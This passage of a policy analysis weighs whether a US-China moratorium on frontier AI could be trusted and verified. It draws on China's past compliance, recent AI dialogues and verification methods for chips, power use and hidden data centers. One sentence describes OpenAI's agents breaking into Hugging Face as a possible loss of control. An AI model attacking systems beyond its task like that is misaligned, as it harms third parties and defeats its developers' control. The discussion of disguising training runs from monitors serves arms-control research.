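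In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump said he wanted a better one, and his officials wanted limits on China too. When he met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the three governments promised talks on nuclear risks but announced no limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

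Russia's use of inspections as leverage over Ukraine is a bad sign for any moratorium that depends on Russian cooperation. But the United States and China could continue a moratorium without Russia if they kept large numbers of chips from reaching it. China could do much more damage by using inspections as leverage, for example in a dispute over Taiwan. A few years without inspections did not greatly change the nuclear balance, but a few months without them might be enough to train a forbidden AI model.

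### China's own record

Russia's conduct is only indirect evidence of how China would behave. Four promises China has made, on nuclear testing, cyber theft, Hong Kong and trade, are more useful evidence, though none closely resembles a moratorium.

China carried out 45 known nuclear tests before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting a secret test on June 22, 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nur. American officials said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

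The public evidence set out in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) is inconclusive. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart. It can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake and said that it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, adds that analysts could have mistaken a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment for a nuclear test.

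Even a useful nuclear test could produce a small signal. An American official estimated the explosion at 10 tons, assuming China had not muffled it, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. A cavity in rock can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so the explosion could have been 200 to 400 tons, enough to help improve a weapon design. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) notes that China has a strong incentive to collect more data because it has tested relatively little. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes an earlier State Department report which said that China frequently blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. But the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such Chinese tests.

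Short-notice inspections might have settled the dispute, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that they are unavailable because the treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it. In August an American official used the accusation to justify preparing for new tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. A suspicion that nobody could resolve might similarly give a president a reason to leave an AI moratorium.

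In September 2015, after Barack Obama had threatened sanctions, he and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies, or knowingly support others who did. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by suspected Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces, which may have contributed, and some hackers may have become better at hiding.

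The improvement did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese cyber theft was continuing, and the Justice Department charged two hackers who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. In China's defense, the promise did not cover ordinary espionage, and it is often hard to tell whether a hacker wants a secret for the government or for a company. Still, the case suggests that the threat of sanctions can influence Chinese behavior for a time.

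China's promise on Hong Kong lasted longer. In a 1984 declaration with Britain, China promised the city a high degree of autonomy and an unchanged way of life for 50 years after the handover in 1997. Many of the city's freedoms survived for two decades. After the huge protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law that authorities used against opposition politicians and newspapers. In March 2021, Britain declared China in "ongoing non-compliance" with the declaration. China replied that Hong Kong was its internal affair and that Britain had no right to supervise it.

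Everyone could see this breach, so better monitoring would not have prevented it. Britain had few ways to punish China, and the party thought its authority was at stake. Hong Kong had also become less valuable as a partner, as its economy went from nearly 20 percent of the size of mainland China's in 1997 to about 2 percent in 2020. Powell's argument about shifting power fits this case well, because China had much less to lose by breaking the promise than it did when it made the promise.

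The trade record supports the critics more directly. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought only 58 percent of the total it had committed to, less than it was buying before the trade war. The pandemic and Boeing's problems explain part of the shortfall. But the target was clear and the purchases were easy to count, and Washington still did not raise tariffs when China fell short.

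These cases suggest that China reconsiders its promises when its interests change and pays little attention to commitments that nobody enforces. A moratorium would therefore have to be enforced, and it would have to hold even if China's interests changed. The cases give little support to the idea that Beijing usually signs agreements intending to cheat, since cyber theft seems to have fallen before it rose again, and the Hong Kong promise held for years in important respects.

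### Reasons for China to keep a pause

China's shortage of compute gives it a reason to prefer a pause to an open race. If the winner of a race gets 6, the loser gets nothing and a joint pause is worth 3 to each side, a country with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect only 1.2 from racing. It would prefer to race only if its chance were above 50 percent. A pause would also protect China from an American breakthrough that it might otherwise be unable to prevent.

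But Dodge and Hochberg use the same shortage to explain why China would cheat. A country that would probably lose an open race might win a secret one against a rival that had stopped. Whether it tried would depend on how well it could hide the project, and scarce chips make hiding it harder. On the Korea Times' figures, a secret project that needed 3 percent of the world's AI computing power would take up a fifth of China's total but only 4 percent of America's. Officials and companies would be more likely to notice the loss of a fifth of their country's capacity.

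This restraint could weaken with time. If Chinese factories learned to make large numbers of advanced chips during the pause, an open race would look more attractive to China, and a hidden project would need a smaller share of the country's capacity. Both governments would have to expect this when they signed, which is another reason a short pause would be easier to trust than a long one.

The Chinese Communist Party also has reason to fear AI that it cannot control. It tries to prevent any organization from becoming powerful enough to challenge it, and since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese officials have warned publicly about losing control of AI. But the party might equally conclude that an obedient superintelligence would secure its rule forever. It would therefore keep to a pause out of fear only while it doubted that anyone could make a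 superintelligence obedient.

China's government may not expect superintelligence soon. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading existing kinds of AI through industry, science and public services. A government with those priorities would give up less by accepting a ban on superintelligence, and would have less reason to cheat. But it might change its mind quickly if an American laboratory showed that superintelligence was close.

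### Local officials and companies

Even if Xi wanted to keep the agreement, he would need local governments and companies to obey. Local officials gain from growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Chinese regulators answer to the party and often enforce rules through campaigns, which can be severe, but enforcement weakens between them. A local official might let a favored company underreport a training run or delay an inspection without any instruction from Beijing.

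This kind of evasion has also occurred with environmental rules. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to produce cleaner readings, and a court later convicted them. A larger case involved CFC-11, an ozone-depleting chemical used in insulating foam. China had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, and the following year another team traced 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China.

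Small manufacturers had been using the banned chemical because it was cheap. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped expose them, and after a crackdown by Beijing, emissions fell back by 2019. The Chinese government could enforce the promise once outsiders had shown where the problem was, but discovering it had taken about six years, which would be too long for a moratorium.

China's ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because mining, like AI training, uses specialized chips and large amounts of electricity. In 2020 China had about two-thirds of the world's mining power. After Beijing ordered a crackdown in mid-2021, the University of Cambridge's estimate of China's share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. The estimate relies on miners' reported internet locations, which they can disguise, so many had probably been mining in secret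 all along.

Frontier AI training would be harder to conceal than bitcoin mining, since miners can work separately at small sites while the chips in a training run usually have to exchange data quickly. The central government would also probably take a moratorium more seriously than a rule about bitcoin. In civilian nuclear power, which Beijing considers important, international inspectors already work with Chinese regulators at some facilities. A similar arrangement for AI would give the central government its own reason to find evasive companies, because their violations could end the agreement.

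Washington might still not know whether a company had acted alone or on secret orders. It could give Beijing time to stop the violation and punish those responsible before treating it as a breach by the state. But if Beijing had ordered the work, the project would have more time to finish.

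## What Washington and Beijing have promised each other on AI

The United States and China have promised each other to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but they have not promised to slow AI development. Five tests help show how far either side could rely on such a promise: whether it is in writing, whether both governments' texts agree, whether it is binding, whether anyone can check it, and whether it has survived a change of government.

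None of the promises below is legally binding, and only the first has been through a change of president. The table covers the other three tests.

| Promise | In writing? | Do both texts agree? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, in separate summaries | Yes | No |
| May 2026: the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Only in Chinese statements after the summit | No, the White House left AI out of its list of results | Yes, by whether they meet |
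| September 2026: a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes | On everything but the name | The meetings, but not whether a side reports every incident |
| November 10, 2026: what the dialogue will cover | In a prepared speech by Bessent | American account only | Partly |
| November 19, 2026: humans stay involved in military decisions | No | The Chinese account is more general | No |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

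Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on chips. The foreign ministry's North America department, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical talks on AI, led the Chinese side. No second round followed before Biden left office.

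Biden and Xi agreed on one point when they met in Peru in November 2024. The White House said that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese government's summary made the same point.

The United States gave up very little by making this promise. It had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that a human would stay "in the loop" for such decisions, and no leader has an obvious reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Outsiders also cannot check whether the promise is kept. Giving an officer two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would satisfy its wording, and no foreign inspector will see the software.

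Trump has not publicly renounced the nuclear promise, so in a weak sense it has survived the change of president. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* noted in May 2026 that little cooperation had followed it. The Geneva talks did not survive, though his administration later started a new dialogue led by different officials. A statement that requires no action can outlast an election more easily than a forum that needs staff and a president who wants it to continue.

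### A dialogue with two names

Under Trump, AI was slow to enter talks with China. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi mentioned it among possible areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025). At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

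The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* found that Chinese accounts, in turn, left out the rare-earth commitments that the White House had highlighted, perhaps because Beijing wanted flexibility in carrying them out. By early December, Washington was accusing China of failing to ease rare-earth supplies as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If a moratorium rested on two separate summaries, each government could similarly leave out the parts it might later want to dispute.

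Between September 20 and 23, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue within their existing trade talks and held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

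China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Asked about the difference, a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term. The two texts otherwise match, and both describe talks on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a channel for AI incidents.

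The choice of name could determine which projects had to stop under a moratorium. As the White House uses the word, a ban on "superintelligence" would cover even a translation app. Negotiators would have to write a definition that did not depend on either government's preferred word.

Neither government has defined an incident. Before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). As of November 17, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

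The Hugging Face break-in shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI's agents attacked another American company, so Washington could call the break-in a domestic crime. It could also call the break-in a serious loss of control, which is what China would most want to know about. A government that preferred to say nothing could call it a domestic crime without breaking any published rule.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on November 10, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible topics, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global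 governance*. Exchanging testing methods is the part of the dialogue most relevant to a moratorium, because two governments that tested models differently would probably argue over whether a model had triggered a conditional pause. But the exchange doesn't oblige either side to use the methods or to share the results.

The link to the trade talks gives the dialogue senior officials and a regular schedule. It also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. The first strain came on November 16, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders,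 according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. But the dispute did not end the talks. Xi met Trump three days later, and on November 24 Beijing extended its suspension of some export curbs on minerals.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

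The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

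Even Bessent's version can mean two things. His first phrase covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only major actions and might let a drone choose its own targets in a small clash. "Involved" is also vague. A commander could approve an operation once and leave a thousand individual strikes to software, or could have to confirm each one. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

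Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the loose reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Autonomous weapons can still have human supervisors, so the plan does not contradict the understanding. But requiring a person to approve each strike would take away some of the speed both armed forces want.

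The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that both sides made the same promise. It also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that day that the two countries would have no trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

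After the May summit, Ma (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability* that deals between leaders are only as good as each leader's political strength at home. Trump's party then lost the midterm elections. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the defeat has not changed Trump's basic approach to China. He may be right, but Trump's approach is little guide to that of whoever takes office in January 2029.

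### What each government says about slowing down

In mid-September Trump rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026). That guardrail would be of little use to a foreign government, since it disappears when the president leaves office. Around the same time, his officials were holding their first AI session with China. Roytburg (2026) pointed out the contrast in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, before the Washington summit ended.

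By November his language had changed, though not consistently. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, back in Washington, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He also said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

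None of this amounts to support for a slowdown. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win, Bessent treated the limits on military AI and the race as separate matters, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." That goal is compatible with a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not with a promise to stop training better models. Not everyone in Washington shares it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She does not speak for her party, but a later government could be friendlier to a moratorium than this one.

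Beijing sounds more welcoming, but it has not offered to slow down either. Xi usually says that AI should remain under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further in October and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A country could agree to both without delaying its next model.

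The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this position on September 28 in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A moratorium between the two countries could avoid this disagreement at first, but including other countries with advanced chips would probably bring it back.

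Chinese state television made the most specific demand when it asked Washington to bind its own companies first. The demand appeared in the post from which the Center for American Progress took the phrase "genuine security threat". It is convenient for China, because it would slow the country in the lead and place no burden on China. It is also reasonable in one respect, because the companies with the most advanced models are mostly American, and a law restraining them would be much better evidence of American intentions than anything Trump said in Shenzhen.

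Suspicion makes such a first move harder. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If America restrained its own companies, some in Beijing might see this as weakness and decide to speed up. Bessent's claim that China would not pause rests on similar distrust.

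### How American AI policy has reversed

Beijing can also compare American promises with the way Washington treats its own rules. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to share their safety test results. A cap on training runs would need similar reports. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the government had not yet made the reporting requirement a permanent regulation.

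A rule on chip exports lasted even less time. In Biden's last week as president, the Commerce Department divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries such as China and Russia remained shut out. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

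Later reversals happened within a single administration. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. In July it said it would allow them, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. By November 2026 he was saying he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would be fine with it getting none. KJZZ reports that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, favored selling chips to China while Bessent was more hawkish, and that Trump acknowledged both views. To predict American policy, a rival would have to track the influence of individual advisers as well as elections.

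The administration also changed its attitude to new models. It had begun by removing reporting duties, but by 2026 it was using export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had itself withheld Mythos, a powerful model, from public release because it feared hackers would exploit it. By November Bessent was proposing talks with China on how to test models before release.

These reversals make any American promise on AI look fragile. The first two removed controls, but some of the changes in 2026 added them after the models had become visibly more dangerous. An administration that has changed its policy this much could conceivably accept a pause after a worse accident, though it might also drop the pause once memory of the accident faded.

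### What the companies have promised

Anthropic made the best-known promise by a company to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said the company would stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

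The pledge was public, written and fairly specific, and it lasted less than two and a half years. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic throughout, so a change of leadership doesn't explain its end. Anthropic withdrew openly instead of cheating, and gave much the same reason as Bessent, that stopping alone would let others get ahead. The case is therefore strong evidence against promises to pause alone, but weaker evidence about joint ones, because a moratorium that also bound Anthropic's competitors would remove that reason. A company might still be tempted to race, though, if it thought it was close to a decisive lead.

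The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers more companies but commits them to less. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that it is voluntary and that no court could enforce it.

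Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, including testing by outside experts before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets. Companies are evidently willing to make general safety promises to presidents of either party, which is mildly encouraging. But neither set would have required them to delay a model for the sake of an agreement with China.

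The accord also does little to meet the demand from Chinese state television, because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. The outside auditors could be more useful if they reported to the government as well as to the companies, because Washington would then have better information about its own laboratories to offer in talks with Beijing. Findings kept inside a company would give China no reason for confidence.

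### Whether small promises lead to larger ones

Supporters of the talks think modest agreements prepare the way for harder ones. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September summit for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University likewise values the May meeting for sustained dialogue and shared limits rather than an immediate breakthrough. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides may want to start with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results can build trust.

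The Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments, so the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty.

Sceptics can point to the 2024 nuclear promise, which led to almost nothing. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls "strategic stability", the central phrase of the May summit, "a mutually useful ambiguity" because the two governments define it differently. On that view, vague agreement may hide the rivalry instead of restraining it. Channels can also fail when governments most need them, as when China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

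A kept promise should build little trust if an unreliable government would probably have kept it too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is a reliable partner. They expect a reliable government to keep an easy promise, such as attending a meeting, 95 percent of the time, and an unreliable one to keep it 90 percent of the time. If Washington keeps the promise, their estimate rises only to 51 percent. Keeping ten such promises would raise it only to 63 percent.

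Now suppose the promise is hard to keep, so that an unreliable government would keep it only 40 percent of the time. Keeping it once raises the estimated chance that the government is reliable from 50 percent to 70. Breaking an easy promise lowers that estimate from 50 percent to 33. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why years of polite meetings might do little for a moratorium, while missing a single meeting could harm it.

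On this reasoning, the incident channel could build more trust than anything else the two governments have agreed on. Admitting that a model had escaped its developers' control would embarrass a government and might reveal what its laboratories could do. If Washington or Beijing promptly reported an accident that the other would not have discovered, it would be keeping a promise despite some harm to itself. Silence would be much harder to interpret, because without an independent source of information, neither side could tell whether the other had avoided accidents or concealed one.

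## What inspectors and instruments could detect, and how soon

Neither Washington nor Beijing could rely on the other to admit violations, so a moratorium needs an independent way to detect them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that this method should be reliable and should expose cheating before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

AI is harder to inspect than most weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same. But as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector visiting a data center can't tell what its chips were doing last month. Inspectors would have to work more like auditors, counting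 the chips that factories had made, locating them, checking what they were running, and then searching for undeclared projects.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories for cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could compare a factory's reported output with its purchases of memory and its customers' receipts, so a company hiding chips would have to falsify several sets of records. Koopmanschap and Barten think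 nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

Existing chips are a bigger problem, because most left the factory before any government was tracking them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

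The total is so large that even a 99 percent complete count would miss about 200,000 chips. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would become less useful each year as it aged.

### Finding where they are

Governments could start with simple inspections. Each would declare its AI data centers and register the chips inside them. Foreign inspectors would then visit, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen between visits. Scher and Thiergart judge that this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

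Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small sample. Suppose a data center has registered 50,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the register and ask to see each one, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They have to pick the sample themselves, and the result only shows where the chips are on that day.

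Deciding how often inspectors should visit is harder. Nuclear inspectors can base their schedule on how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to set a schedule this way, which is a good reason to prefer cameras and other continuous monitoring to occasional visits.

A chip could also prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips probably could not resist a determined government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),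 a draft treaty with proposals for enforcing it, reaches the same judgment.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips with secure location checks were at least two years away, and that replacing most existing chips would take more than a year after that. A tamper-resistant device attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

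### Establishing what they are running

Compute accounting is one way to check how a data center uses its chips. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A data center with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 95 percent of them, 720,000 remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, those hours would be enough for a training run of about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Koopmanschap and Barten found that four proposed agreements would cap training runs at levels between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, so this data center could just reach the strictest cap. The unexplained hours of a hundred such data centers would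 total about 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors could verify an entry in the register by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. Because the job might contain trade secrets, they would need a data center that both governments had inspected and trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could also measure a data center's electricity use without seeing any code. During training, chips typically alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase of exchanging results. This makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm that is absent when the chips are answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator was not trying to hide the training, it caught at least 96 percent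 of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only two readings a second, from a meter that the operator does not control.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

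These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's earlier view that power readings would probably not be enough against a determined state. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data instead of measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off their detector. At the detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for a day of readings, inspectors watching 500 innocent sites would have to investigate about 180 false alarms a year. The method is best suited to sites where all large training is forbidden, because the rhythm does not show whether a training run is above or below a cap.

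### Looking for undeclared projects

A large data center is hard to hide from satellites because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Image-recognition software they cite detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

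The 10,000-chip estimate comes from a single study and assumes nobody is hiding the site. Intelligence agencies might do better than public researchers, but a government would try to conceal a forbidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach three of the proposed caps, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

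| Hidden chips | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Strict caps rule out more of the dangerous models, but they are much harder to verify. Under the loosest cap, inspectors would have most of a year to find even a very large hidden site. Under the strictest, a country could break the agreement within a month using a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

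The best evidence of a hidden site may come from the people who build and run it. The paper proposing the draft treaty notes that a data center needs researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might talk. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an even chance that somebody will report it within about four months. If fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, that period grows to about three and a half years. Whistleblowers would probably expose an American project sooner than a Chinese one, because the Chinese staff would be less likely to report it.

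Governments could try to raise these odds by paying informants and offering asylum to their families, as Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors would also need a way to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has used this right. Washington and Beijing might also hesitate to use it, since a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

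### What works now and what would take years

Three broad studies of verification differ on how much governments could check today. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement but that a cheat might spend billions of dollars evading it. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development.

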